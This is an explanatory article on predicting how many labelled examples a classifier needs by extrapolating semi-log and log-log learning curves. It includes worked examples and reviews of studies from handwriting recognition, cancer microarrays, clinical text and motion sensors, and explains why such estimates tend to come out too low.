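# Predicting how much training data a classifier needs from log-scale learning curves, and why the estimate is often too low

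## What is a learning curve, and why extend it to plan data collection?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. A spam filter, for example, labels each email as spam or not spam. Developers build the filter from a training set of emails that people have already labelled. A learning algorithm adjusts the filter until its outputs mostly match those labels. The developers keep a second batch of labelled emails, the test set, out of training, because a filter can do well on the emails used to build it and badly on new ones. Accuracy is the share of test emails that the filter labels correctly, and error is the share it gets wrong. A filter that labels 920 of 1,000 test emails correctly has an accuracy of 92% and an error of 8%.

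More training examples usually make a classifier more accurate. A learning curve plots this relationship, with test performance against the number of training examples, n. Any single training set may be unusually good or bad for its size, so Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define the curve as E(n), the expected error on new examples, averaged over randomly drawn training sets of size n. Researchers approximate it by training on several random subsets of each size and averaging the results.

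Neural network developers often also use the name "learning curve" for a plot of performance over training time, which Viering and Loog call a training curve. In *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, Mohr and van Rijn (2022) call the plot against n an "observation" learning curve and the plot over training time an "iteration" learning curve. They point out that the two look alike but differ because the algorithm passes over the same examples repeatedly during training, so an iteration curve measures what it can extract from a fixed dataset. Only the plot against n, the learning curve proper, is relevant to deciding how much data to collect.

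### One curve on three sets of axes

Suppose a spam filter has the following learning curve. The numbers are invented, and each row has four times as many training messages as the one above.

| Training messages (n) | Accuracy | Error | Gain in accuracy over the row above | Error as a share of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80% | 20% | | |
| 100 | 88% | 12% | 8 points | 60% |
| 400 | 92% | 8% | 4 points | 67% |
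| 1,600 | 94% | 6% | 2 points | 75% |
| 6,400 | 95% | 5% | 1 point | 83% |
| 25,600 | 95.5% | 4.5% | 0.5 points | 90% |

On linear axes, the first four rows fall in the leftmost sixteenth of the plot. Accuracy rises steeply there and then looks flat. A logarithmic axis spreads the rows out because it gives every doubling the same width, so the step from 100 to 200 is as wide as the step from 10,000 to 20,000. Viering and Loog recommend considering a logarithmic axis partly because a linear one can hide small but real gains.

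A semi-log plot has n on a logarithmic axis and accuracy on a linear one. A straight line, A(n) = p + q log n, means that every doubling of the data adds the same number of percentage points to accuracy. The filter's gains halve from row to row, so its curve flattens. A log-log plot has both n and error on logarithmic axes, and a straight line means that every doubling reduces the error by the same percentage. The filter's error falls to 60% of its previous value at the first step but only to 90% at the last, so this curve flattens too.

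### The power law and the three regions

A curve that is exactly straight on log-log axes is a power law:

E(n) = b n^(-c)

Taking logarithms gives log E = log b - c log n, a line with slope -c. The exponent c sets how fast error falls, since each doubling of n multiplies the error by 2^(-c). A doubling leaves 71% of the error when c = 0.5 and 93% when c = 0.1.

A pure power law heads towards zero error, which few real tasks allow. The usual remedy is to add a constant:

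E(n) = f + b n^(-c)

Here f is the error floor, the error that remains however much data of the same kind the team adds, and 1 - f is the highest reachable accuracy. The rest of the error, b n^(-c), is the reducible error. The spam filter follows this formula with f = 0.04, b = 0.8 and c = 0.5. Its reducible error is 16 points at 25 messages and halves each time the number of messages quadruples, to 8, 4, 2, 1 and then half a point. This is an exact power law, so the bend on the log-log plot comes entirely from the 4-point floor. Viering and Loog call a non-zero floor "a necessity in any challenging real-world setting". *Addressing the Challenge of Defining Valid Proteomic Biomarkers and Classifiers* fits the error of a classifier of protein measurements as 0.02 + 1.052 n^(-0.597), which gives a floor of 2% and an error of 10% at about 75 samples.

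The formula cannot hold at the far left of the plot, because it gives the spam filter an error of 84% after a single training message, which is worse than tossing a coin. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) sketches the learning curve on log-log axes as three regions, from left to right. In the small-data region, the classifier does little better than guess. In the power-law region, error falls along a straight line. In the irreducible region, the curve levels off at the floor.

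The slow start was clear when they trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 object classes. With fewer than roughly 25 images per class, the error stayed close to 99.9%, the rate for random guessing. This part of the curve, with only a handful of examples per class, is the few-shot region. Even when a classifier beats guessing there, its error often falls more slowly than it does later. Figueroa, Zeng-Treitler and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting sample size required for classification performance*, leave out the slow start and divide the curve into a fast rise, a turning point and a plateau. Their classifiers had only two classes to separate and started from 16 examples, and a slow start takes up almost no width on a linear axis.

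In their own experiments, Hestness and colleagues reached the levelling-off in their sketch only on toy problems, but it also occurs with real data. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, ran a contest in which researchers predicted who in the Netherlands would have a child within three years. They scored the entries by F1, which combines the share of actual births a model finds with the share of its predicted births that happen. A perfect model scores 1. The best model for the national registers scored 0.59 after training on about four million people. It still scored 0.50 when trained on about a thousand people, the size of a survey, and the gains were marginal beyond roughly 100,000.

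### Where the floor comes from

Overlapping classes are one source of error that more training data cannot remove. The same wording may be a genuine invoice for one recipient and a fraud for another, so a filter that uses only the wording will misclassify one of them. The Bayes error is the error of the best possible classifier for the given inputs.

A textbook case that Viering and Loog take from earlier work by Peterson has an exact solution. Each example is a number x, drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, and x is also the probability that the example belongs to the first of two classes. The best possible rule picks the first class whenever x exceeds one half, and it is wrong a quarter of the time. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, has the error

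1/3 + (3n + 5) / (2(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3))

The second term approaches zero as n grows and is already about 0.01 at ten examples, so the error approaches one third. A quarter of all predictions are wrong because the classes overlap, and another twelfth are wrong because of the copying rule.

Wrong labels also raise the error floor. If 3% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a filter that is always right will score 97%. Hestness and colleagues note that mistakes in the training labels can also leave error that more data will not remove.

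A classifier may also be too simple for its task. In the same experiments, a speech recogniser with 1.7 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio. One with 6 million parameters levelled off at around 860 hours, and one with 87 million stayed near the straight line for longer. A team can lower this kind of floor by switching to a larger model, so f depends on the classifier and its data, not only on the task. It is hard to tell from the curve alone which source is causing the floor. Hestness and colleagues suggest comparing the classifier with people. If people make fewer errors from the same inputs, a better model should be possible.

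For the birth predictions, Sivak and colleagues simulated the chance involved in conception, miscarriage and failed contraception, and estimated that it alone would cap F1 between 0.88 and 0.96 for the register data. The curve flattened at 0.59, so such chance explains only part of the shortfall. Some of the rest is probably due to information missing from the registers. The survey asked people whether they intended to have children, and the best survey model, trained on fewer than a thousand people, made more accurate predictions on the same test group than the register model trained on millions. Mohr and van Rijn recommend collecting new kinds of information about each example, rather than more examples, when performance is near the noise limit of the data.

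### The planning problem

Suppose a team has 400 labelled messages (its pilot set), a filter that is 92% accurate and a target of 95%. The team can measure the learning curve up to n = 400 by training on parts of the pilot set, but it has no measurements beyond that. It needs to know the data requirement, which is the smallest total number of training examples at which the classifier reaches the target.

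For the invented filter, the answer is 6,400. A target of 94% would have needed only 1,600, and no amount of data would reach 96%. Because one percentage point can quadruple the requirement, a small error in the height of the curve leads to a large error in the estimated dataset size. The estimate ratio, which is the estimated data requirement divided by the true one, measures the error in dataset size. If a team extends its curve and estimates 1,600 when the true requirement is 6,400, its estimate ratio is 0.25, and any ratio below 1 is an underestimate.

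The simplest way to extend the curve is to fit a straight line through the pilot results on semi-log or log-log axes, which is called a log-linear fit. Other ways to choose a training set size are cruder. Kruzel and Klein (2026) say in *Data-Efficient Deep Learning* that the old rule of ten examples per feature or parameter is generally insufficient for modern deep networks. *Determinants of Training Corpus Size for Clinical Text Classification* (2026) reports that people in that field typically annotate 200 to 500 documents because of limits on time and money, without justifying the number.

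"Reaches the target" is somewhat ambiguous because the learning curve is an average, and a team gets one training set, which may turn out worse than average. Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, therefore distinguish the size at which the average model passes the target from the larger size at which, say, 80% of models would pass it. Extending a learning curve estimates the first size unless the planner adds a margin.

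### What it costs to be wrong

An estimate that is too high wastes labelling work. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of 100,000 driving images with ten cars in each. Outlining one object takes 15 to 40 seconds, so the whole set takes between 170 and 460 days of round-the-clock work. One person working eight-hour shifts would need about 520 to 1,390 working days, or roughly two to six years.

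Labelling images is faster when software drafts the outlines and a person corrects them. In *Speeding up the annotation process in semantic segmentation industrial applications* (2026), such drafts cut labelling time for materials-science images by 73% to 84%. Some reported savings don't come from a direct test. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) discusses a comparison between a measured 34 seconds per corrected outline and an estimated 108 seconds for older hand-drawn ones, without a trial on matched users. Labelling that needs expert judgement is still slow. For *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes*, researchers recruited fifteen clinicians to label 300 intensive-care notes. Ten of them quit, the work took around 15 months, and the pilot set became the final dataset.

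If an estimate is too low, the team needs another round of estimating, collecting, retraining and refitting. For a carmaker this means sending out a fleet of drivers again, and for a hospital it means taking more of its clinicians' time. In *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2022), Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues compare the costs of collecting too much data and too little. Their imaginary start-up pays $1 per image, plans its collection once a year for five years, and loses $1,000,000 in expected profit if its detector misses the target at the end. Collecting 100,000 unnecessary images would therefore cost it a tenth of what it would lose by missing the target. An underestimate in the first year delays the start-up, but the same underestimate in the fifth year loses it the $1,000,000. The worst outcome they mention is that a team pays for the data and only then learns that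 its target was infeasible.

### Who uses the method

Many of the examples come from medicine, because its labels come from specialists. Figueroa and colleagues worked with sentences about smoking from hospital discharge summaries. Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025), in *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, estimated how many chest X-rays a developer must label for each of 21 conditions. *Machine Learning for Diagnosis of Hematologic Diseases in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* estimates that reaching 85% accuracy on spine scans takes more than 553 training samples. *How Many Labels Are Enough?* (2026) extends curves from the first 10% to 30% of the labels in several medical image collections. Kruzel and Klein apply the idea to motion sensors in phones and wearables, where labelling often requires video of what the wearer was doing. Mahmood and colleagues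 apply it to computer vision, including object detection for self-driving cars. *In-context learning predicts clinical endpoints from bulk transcriptomes across diseases and platforms* (2026) applies it to planning biomedical studies, with a tool that uses a pilot of 30 people to forecast how well a model will predict patients' outcomes in the full study.

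## How is the line fitted and turned into a number of examples?

To estimate how much data it needs, a team measures the learning curve as far as its pilot set allows, fits a formula to the measurements, and solves the formula for the number of examples n at which accuracy reaches the target. Measuring takes most of the time, because the team has to train many classifiers. Figueroa and colleagues needed several days on a laptop for their slowest curve, though only a few hours for most of the others. If the formula is a straight line, a pocket calculator is enough for the fitting and solving.

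### Measuring the pilot curve

Suppose a team has 2,600 labelled examples. It sets aside 1,000 as a test set and shuffles the other 1,600, its pilot set. The training sets are the first 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 shuffled examples. These sets are nested, meaning that each contains all the smaller ones, so neighbouring points on the curve differ because of the added examples, not an entirely new draw. Doubling the size each time spaces the points evenly on a logarithmic axis.

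The team trains a new classifier on each subset and scores all five on the same 1,000 test examples. One random order may give unusually good scores, so the team reshuffles the data, repeats the whole run and averages the scores at each size. Repeats help least at the largest sizes, which matter most for extending the curve, because larger subsets share more of their examples. Two random subsets of 800 from the pilot set of 1,600 share half their examples on average, and the full set contains the same examples in every shuffle.

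Many learning algorithms also have settings the developer chooses, such as the size of a neural network. Viering and Loog point out that the best settings can depend strongly on n, so the team should choose them again for each subset. If the team tunes them only once, on all 1,600 examples, the classifiers trained on 100 will do worse than they could, and the curve will look too steep.

A team with only 200 labeled examples cannot set aside 1,000 for testing, but it can draw a random training set of the size it wants, test on all the remaining examples, and repeat with new draws. Viering and Loog consider this a good alternative to cross-validation, which divides the data into equal parts and tests on each in turn. Cross-validation leaves some examples unused when the training sets are small.

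### Three formulas and their solutions

The usual way to fit a line is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. If A* is the target accuracy and E* = 1 - A* is the error it allows, each formula can be solved directly for the number of examples needed.

| Fit | Formula | Solved for n |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-log | A(n) = p + q log n | n = 10^((A* - p)/q), with logarithms to base 10 |
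| Log-log | E(n) = b n^(-c) | n = (b / E*)^(1/c) |
| Power law with a floor | E(n) = f + b n^(-c) | n = (b / (E* - f))^(1/c), if E* is above f |

The last solution comes from subtracting f from both sides, dividing by b and raising the result to the power -1/c. The invented spam filter in the previous section had f = 0.04, b = 0.8 and c = 0.5. For a target error of 5%, the formula gives (0.8 / 0.01)^2 = 6,400, as before.

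The power 1/c magnifies small errors. If c is 0.275, then 1/c is about 3.6, and overestimating b by 10% raises the estimated data requirement by about 41%. The semi-log and log-log formulas also give an answer for any target below 100%, however unrealistic, while the formula with a floor can show that a target is out of reach.

The floor makes fitting harder because no choice of axes turns the formula into a straight line unless f is already known. The team can try many values of f, subtracting each from the measured errors and fitting a straight line to the logarithms of what remains, then keep the value that gives the closest fit. Alternatively, a computer can adjust f, b and c together to fit the errors on their original scale, which is called non-linear least squares. Viering and Loog note that the two methods can give different answers, because the curve closest to the logarithms of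 the errors is not generally the closest to the errors themselves.

### A worked example

Suppose the five training sets give accuracies of 65.1%, 71.5%, 76.6%, 80.6% and 83.7%, and the team wants 90%.

For the semi-log fit, count doublings from the middle size, 400, so that the five sizes become -2, -1, 0, 1 and 2. The least-squares slope is the sum of each position times its accuracy, divided by the sum of the squared positions, which is 10:

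(-2 × 65.1 - 71.5 + 80.6 + 2 × 83.7) / 10 = 4.63

Accuracy therefore rises by about 4.6 points per doubling. The line passes through the mean accuracy, 75.5%, at n = 400. The target is 14.5 points higher. Reaching it takes 14.5 / 4.63 = 3.13 doublings, so the estimate is 400 × 2^3.13, or about 3,500 examples. In the notation of the table above, p is 35.5 and q is 15.4, with accuracy in percent.

The log-log fit follows the same steps with the natural logarithm of the error. The errors are 34.9%, 28.5%, 23.4%, 19.4% and 16.3%, and their logarithms are 3.552, 3.350, 3.153, 2.965 and 2.791. The slope per doubling is

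(-2 × 3.552 - 3.350 + 2.965 + 2 × 2.791) / 10 = -0.1907

Dividing the slope of -0.1907 per doubling by the logarithm of 2, which is 0.693, and dropping the minus sign gives an exponent c of about 0.275. Each doubling leaves e^(-0.1907), or about 83%, of the error. The mean of the logarithms is 3.1623, and the logarithm of the 10% target error is 2.3026. Closing the difference of 0.8597 takes 0.8597 / 0.1907 = 4.51 doublings from 400, so the estimate is about 9,100 examples. The fitted formula, E(n) = 1.23 n^(-0.275), gives about 9,200 because its coefficients are rounded.

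| Training examples | Measured accuracy | Semi-log fit | Log-log fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65.1% | 66.2% | 65.4% |
| 200 | 71.5% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| 400 | 76.6% | 75.5% | 76.4% |
| 800 | 80.6% | 80.1% | 80.5% |
| 1,600 | 83.7% | 84.8% | 83.9% |
| Estimate for 90% | | about 3,500 | about 9,100 |

Both estimates include the 1,600 training examples the team already has, so it would collect another 1,900 under the semi-log fit or 7,500 under the log-log fit.

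One estimate is 2.6 times the other, even though both lines fit the measured points well. R², the share of the variation in the plotted values that a line accounts for, is 0.98 for the semi-log fit and 0.999 for the log-log fit. But R² describes only how well a line matches the range the team has measured, and both estimates lie outside that range.

Viering and Loog recommend holding back part of the curve and predicting it, which is a more demanding check. Lines fitted to the first four accuracies predict 86.4% (semi-log) and 84.1% (log-log) at 1,600 examples, where the measured accuracy is 83.7%. Both predictions are too high, but the log-log prediction is much closer. This check extrapolates only one doubling beyond the fitted points, while the log-log estimate extrapolates two and a half doublings beyond the pilot set.

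### Attaching an interval

A standard regression calculation converts the scatter of the points around a line into a 95% confidence band, and the places where the edges of the band cross the target give an interval for the number of training examples. In the example, the interval is about 2,100 to 7,900 for the semi-log fit and 7,700 to 11,000 for the log-log fit. The two intervals barely overlap, although they come from the same five accuracies, because each is calculated as if its line had the right shape and allows only for scatter around it.

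The calculation also treats the errors in the five points as independent, but they are correlated because all five classifiers are scored on the same test set. An unusually easy test set raises every score. With 1,000 test examples, a measured accuracy of 84% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a one-point shift would not be unusual. If the five true accuracies are all one point lower than measured, a log-log fit to the corrected values gives 12,200 examples; if they are all one point higher, it gives 6,800. Further reshuffling of the pilot set cannot remove this error, because every repeat uses the same test examples.

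Viering and Loog caution that standard intervals assume normally distributed errors around the curve, which is doubtful for a quantity that cannot fall below zero. A planner can reasonably treat such an interval as the smallest plausible range.

### Origins in handwriting recognition and cancer research

Early work on extending learning curves had different aims. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, wanted to save computing time. At AT&T Bell Laboratories, they had a database of 60,000 handwritten digits and too many neural network designs to train each one on all of it. They proposed training each design on smaller subsets and extending its curve to the full database.

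They plotted two errors. The test error falls towards the floor as n grows. The training error, which is the share of its own training examples that a classifier gets wrong, usually rises towards the same floor, because a small training set is easy to fit and a large one is harder. In the simplest version of their model, the two curves approach the floor at the same rate from opposite sides:

test error = f + b n^(-c)

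training error = f - b n^(-c)

Adding the test and training errors gives 2f, a constant, so half the sum is the floor. Subtracting the training error from the test error gives 2b n^(-c), which plots as a straight line on log-log axes and gives b and the exponent c. Suppose the spam filter has a test error of 6% and a training error of 2% at 1,600 messages, and 5% and 3% at 6,400. The sum is 8% both times, so the floor is 4%. The difference halves from 4 points to 2 when the number of messages quadruples, so the exponent is 0.5. This method needs only two training sizes to find the floor, one fewer than using test errors alone.

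In their largest test, Cortes and colleagues trained a modified version of LeNet, an early network for reading digits, on three subsets of up to 12,000 digits. The extended curve predicted that, after training on all 60,000 digits, its test error would be less than half that of the original LeNet. They then spent about three weeks training it on the full database, and the measured error agreed well with the prediction.

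The symmetric model holds only for fairly large training sets. At 100 messages, it would give the spam filter a training error of -4%. It also doesn't help with a classifier that labels all its training examples correctly, as large neural networks often can. The training error is then zero at every size, so the sum and the difference both equal the test error and add no information about the floor.

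In *Modeling decision tree performance with the power law*, Frey and Fisher (1999) trained C4.5, a program that learns a decision tree (a branching series of questions about each example), on different-sized subsets of public datasets. They fitted a power law to the errors and proposed using it to plan data collection, by estimating how much data an acceptable error rate would take and whether collecting more would be worth the cost. Their formula had no floor, so it is the log-log fit. According to Viering and Loog, it beat the alternatives Frey and Fisher tried, including the semi-log line, on 12 of 14 datasets.

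Mukherjee, Tamayo and colleagues (2003), in *Estimating Dataset Size Requirements for Classifying DNA Microarray Data*, developed the idea into a full procedure for medical studies. A DNA microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample, and each additional sample is expensive. They choose ten training sizes and, at each size, randomly split the data into training and test sets 50 times. They then fit a power law with a floor to the average errors by trying different values of the floor, as described above.

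The fit leaves out training sizes at which the classifier might only be guessing. To find them, the training labels are shuffled, and classifiers trained on the shuffled labels are tested against correct ones. A size is left out if at least 5% of these classifiers do as well as the real classifier does on average. This removes the slow start of the curve, where a power law does not hold.

Their largest dataset had 280 samples of tumours and normal tissue. Fitted to training sizes up to 210, the curve was

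E(n) = 0.0098 + 1.42 n^(-0.52)

The fitted curve gives an error of 8.6% at 279 samples. Leave-one-out testing, which trained on 279 samples and tested on the remaining one, for each sample in turn, gave an error of 7.0%. Extended to 400 samples, the curve gives 7.3%.

Instead of a confidence interval, Mukherjee and colleagues fit two more curves, one to the lower quartile of the errors over the 50 splits and one to the upper quartile. At 400 samples these curves give errors of 4.7% and 8.9%, which looks fairly precise. Solving all three curves for an error of 5% gives about 950 samples for the average, 350 for the lower quartile and 1,500 for the upper. The upper figure is useful to a planner because it approximates the sample size at which three-quarters of the trained classifiers would meet the target.

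Mukherjee and colleagues tried the procedure on eight cancer datasets. Five required distinguishing tissue types, and for four of these the predicted error was within two percentage points of the error measured on nearly the whole dataset. For the fifth, leukaemia, the predicted error was 5.6%, but the classifier made no errors. The other three datasets involved predicting how patients would fare, which is harder. Their classifiers needed 45 to 65 samples to convincingly outperform classifiers trained on shuffled labels, and the datasets had only 58 to 78 samples. They fitted curves to these datasets anyway, as a rough guide, and the predicted errors were six to eight percentage points too high.

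### The test by Figueroa and colleagues

Figueroa and colleagues ran the most direct test of the method on small pilots, using three datasets: 7,016 sentences from discharge summaries labelled as describing smokers or non-smokers, 8,449 labelled as describing past or current smokers, and 5,000 artificial waveforms. They trained a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a straight boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest examples of each.

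The study chose training examples either at random or by one of three forms of active learning, in which an algorithm picks the examples predicted to be most informative. Using these four methods on three datasets gave 12 learning curves. Each curve started at 16 examples and grew in steps of 16, and each point was the average of 100 runs.

They fitted a power law with a floor to the start of each curve and compared its predictions with the rest. The first fit used five points, up to 80 examples, because they had found that fewer did not work well. They then added one point at a time, up to 992 examples for the text datasets and 480 for the waveforms, for 568 fits in total. They gave more weight to points from larger training sets, which should be better guides to the rest of the curve, so the tenth point had ten times the weight of the first. Compared with the unweighted fit of Mukherjee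 and colleagues, this weighting reduced the average error in every comparison but one, which was a tie.

The average error of the fits fell below 0.01, or one percentage point of accuracy, after 80 to 560 examples, depending on the dataset and the selection method. Figueroa and colleagues calculated 95% intervals from how sharply the fit worsens as its parameters change. The intervals narrowed quickly as they added points, but they warn that these intervals may sometimes be too narrow.

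That 0.01 is an error in predicted accuracy, and a planner needs to know the error in the data requirement. For a power law with a floor, a small error δ in the height of the curve changes the estimated n by a proportion of roughly

δ / (c (E* - f))

The effect is large when the exponent is small or when the target is close to the floor. In the worked example, the log-log fit has c = 0.275, E* = 0.10 and no floor, so an error of one percentage point changes the estimate by roughly 36%. By exact calculation, the team needs about 6,400 examples rather than 9,100 if the fitted curve is one point too pessimistic at the target, and about 13,300 if it is one point too optimistic. A fit could therefore meet the 0.01 standard and still be wrong by nearly half in the number of examples.

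The pilots were also better than a real pilot of the same size. Each of the 100 runs drew its examples from a pool of thousands of labelled sentences or waveforms, so the point at 80 examples averages over many different sets of 80. A team with only 80 labelled examples can reshuffle them but can't draw new ones. Nine of the 12 curves came from active learning, while most teams planning a dataset collect examples at random.

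### Seer: fitting counts instead of logarithms

Seer, a program described in Kadie's doctoral thesis (1995), takes a different statistical approach. The thesis came two years after the paper by Cortes and colleagues and four years before the one by Frey and Fisher. Kadie believed Seer was the first practical use of learning curves to estimate how many training examples a classifier needs. The thesis does not mention Cortes and colleagues, but their purpose was to save computing, not labelling.

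Kadie objects to least squares because accuracy comes from counting right and wrong answers. If a classifier gets five out of five test examples right, its measured error is zero, which has no logarithm, so a log-log fit breaks down. Random scatter also depends on the accuracy, whereas ordinary least squares assumes it is constant. With 100 test examples, the standard error is 5 points at 50% accuracy but about 2 points at 95%.

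Seer uses maximum likelihood instead. It selects the curve that gives the highest probability to the numbers of right answers observed across all training sizes. This works even when five answers out of five are right, because a curve that predicts 90% accuracy at that size gives that result a probability of 0.9^5, or 59%.

The shape of the curve is different as well. Seer's standard curve starts at the accuracy expected after a single training example, which it works out from how common each class is. It then fits two numbers, the highest reachable accuracy, M, and a measure of difficulty, d. For two equally common classes, the formula simplifies to

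A(n) = M - (2M - 1) d / (n - 1 + 2d)

For large n, the reducible error falls in proportion to 1/n, so the exponent is in effect fixed at 1. The log-log fit instead estimates the exponent and fixes the floor at zero.

Kadie tested Seer with C4.5 on three datasets, for diagnosing soybean disease, heart disease and hearing problems. In 30 trials on each dataset, Seer received 100 random examples and predicted the accuracy at 218 to 300 examples, nearly the full dataset. The mean prediction was 84.0% for soybeans and 74.9% for heart disease, against measured accuracies of 84.0% and 75.2%. For hearing problems it was 74.6%, about four points below the measured 78.8%. Kadie also fitted a logistic curve, a standard choice for yes-or-no data. This curve rises towards 100% accuracy, with no error floor, and all 90 of its predictions were too high.

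Individual trials varied much more than these averages suggest. The thesis opens with a prediction for hearing problems that matches the measured 78.8% exactly, but this was the best of 30 trials. The median trial predicted 71.7% and the worst 60.6%. Kadie attributes most of the bad predictions to unrepresentative pilots. In the worst heart-disease trial, the classifier was more than 80% accurate on the 100 examples available, although the full dataset supported only 75%. No fitting method can correct for an unrepresentative pilot, and Figueroa and colleagues largely avoided the problem by averaging over draws from a large pool. Seer doesn't provide a confidence interval, because it tests on the same examples at every training size, so the results are not independent.

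Better statistics also don't determine which curve to use. If the classifier in the worked example has two equally common classes, Seer's formula with M = 0.865 and d = 70 gives accuracies of 65.1%, 71.4%, 77.0%, 81.1% and 83.6%, all within half a percentage point of the pilot results. That curve levels off at 86.5%, so a planner who trusted it would conclude that no amount of data could reach 90%.

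## Why does a small pilot fit a straight line and hide the bend?

The worked example is invented, so its true learning curve is known:

A(n) = 0.95 - 1.5 n^(-0.35)

All five pilot accuracies are within a tenth of a percentage point of this curve. Its error floor is 5%, and the true data requirement for 90% accuracy is (1.5 / 0.05)^(1/0.35), or about 16,600 examples. The semi-log fit gave 3,500, an estimate ratio of 0.21, and the log-log fit gave 9,100, a ratio of 0.55. A team that stopped at 3,500 examples would reach 86.4% accuracy, and one that stopped at 9,100 would reach 88.8%. Seer's formula levelled off at 86.5%, which would have led the team to give up on a target it could reach.

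All three curves came within about a percentage point of every pilot accuracy. Very different curves can fit a pilot this closely because a short stretch of a power law is nearly straight and the pilot contains little information about the floor.

### A logarithm is a power law with a vanishing exponent

The accuracy form of a power law with a floor can be written as

A(n) = p + q (1 - n^(-c)) / c

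This is the usual formula with b = q/c and a highest reachable accuracy of p + q/c. To see what happens when the exponent c is small, write n^(-c) as e^(-c ln n) and expand it:

n^(-c) = 1 - c ln n + (c ln n)²/2 - ...

Subtracting this from 1 and dividing by c gives ln n plus terms that vanish as c goes to zero. At n = 16, (1 - n^(-c)) / c is 2.42 when c = 0.1 and 2.73 when c = 0.01, and ln 16 is 2.77. As c goes to zero, the formula becomes the semi-log line, A(n) = p + q ln n. The highest reachable accuracy, p + q/c, grows without bound at the same time, so a semi-log line is a power law with an infinitely high ceiling, which no real classifier can have.

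Comparing the gains from successive doublings shows how close a curve is to this limit. Under a power law, each doubling adds 2^(-c) times as much accuracy as the one before it. That factor is 78% for the example's exponent of 0.35 and 100% for a logarithm. The four doublings in the example add 6.4, 5.1, 4.0 and 3.1 points, so the last gain is about half the first. With an exponent of 0.1, the last gain would be 81% of the first, and random scatter could easily hide the difference.

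A straight line also appears to fit better when the pilot covers a narrower range of training sizes, because the gap between a gently bending curve and the best line through it grows roughly with the square of the number of doublings covered. Over the four doublings from 100 to 1,600, the semi-log line misses the measured accuracies by up to 1.1 points. If the team fitted only the results at 400, 800 and 1,600, which span two doublings, the largest miss would be 0.3 points.

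### Semi-log lines on motion sensors

Kruzel and Klein make the most recent case for the semi-log line. They fitted accuracy = a log(n) + b to six public datasets of movement recordings from 142 people in total. Five of the datasets are for recognising activities such as walking, and the sixth is for working out where someone is carrying a phone. Each dataset also has a simpler two-class version, such as moving versus still, so there are twelve learning curves.

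They trained the same neural network at ten evenly spaced sizes, from 10,000 to 100,000 samples for the two-class tasks and from 35,000 to 350,000 for the others. At each size, they trained on several random subsets and averaged the scores on a fixed test set. They had first tried power-law, exponential and polynomial curves, but judged that the logarithm fit most consistently.

To decide how large a pilot must be, they fit the line to the first two sizes, then the first three, and so on up to all ten. They compare each line with a reference line at all ten sizes and average the percentage differences. The reference appears to be the fit to all ten points, since that fit's deviation is zero in their results. The "stability point" is the smallest number of sizes at which the average difference falls within a tolerance of 5% or 2% for the multi-class tasks and 2% or 1% for the two-class ones.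 Four of the six multi-class datasets met the 5% tolerance with about four sizes, and all six met the 2% tolerance with nine.

This rule compares one logarithmic fit with another, not with the measured accuracies. Two fits of the same wrong shape can agree closely, especially when they share most of their points. The slopes are more informative. If accuracy really rose with the logarithm of n, the slope a would stay about the same as larger sizes came in. These are the slopes for the multi-class tasks:

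| Dataset | First 2 sizes (to 70,000) | First 4 (to 140,000) | First 7 (to 245,000) | All 10 (to 350,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile Pos | 43.1 | 27.2 | 16.9 | 12.4 |
| PAMAP2 | 31.6 | 20.9 | 13.9 | 10.2 |
| REALDISP | 9.2 | 6.6 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| UCI HAR | 5.9 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| WISDM | 5.3 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| MotionSense | 8.1 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 7.7 |

The slope falls from the first column to the last in all six rows, and also in four of the six two-class tasks. For PAMAP2, which has 18 activities, it falls by two-thirds. A line fitted to PAMAP2's first four sizes predicts an accuracy of about 105% at 350,000 samples, while a line fitted to all ten predicts 87%. So most of these curves bend within a range of only 3.3 doublings. MotionSense fits the logarithm best, with a slope that hardly changes until the last few sizes.

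Kruzel and Klein conclude that accuracy on such tasks "saturates in a predictable logarithmic fashion", in contrast to unbounded power laws. This seems backwards, because a logarithm grows without limit, whereas a power law with a floor levels off. Their formula for UCI HAR passes 100% accuracy at about 3 million samples.

A small average deviation can also hide a large error in the estimated data requirement. For UCI HAR, the line fitted to three training-set sizes is within 1% of the reference line on average, which meets even the stricter tolerance. But the three-size line predicts that 95% accuracy requires roughly 610,000 samples, while the reference line predicts 960,000.

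Planners also need to know what n counts, which is unclear here. Kruzel and Klein describe a sample as a one-second window that overlaps the next by half, but 1.8 hours of UCI HAR recordings would contain only about 13,000 such windows. The same recordings would contain about 324,000 single sensor readings, so n may count readings. Changing the unit would change the intercept b but not the slope, so it does not affect the evidence for a bend.

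### The clinical and image studies

In *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data*, Silvey and Liu (2024) used a power law with a ceiling as their standard curve. They switched to a logarithm only where the power law fitted badly, typically on datasets that needed a relatively large sample before performance became stable. Kruzel and Klein nevertheless cite this study as evidence that a logarithm often describes accuracy better than a power law.

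They also measured AUC rather than accuracy. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the condition than to one who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They ran four algorithms on each of 16 datasets, which ranged from 70,000 to 1,000,000 patients. Half of the datasets were artificially generated from smaller real ones. For each of the 64 combinations, they estimated how many patients were needed to bring the AUC within 0.02 of its value on the full dataset. The median was 696 patients for logistic regression, a simple linear method, and 12,298 for a small neural network. In 59 of the 64 cases, the number was below 50,000.

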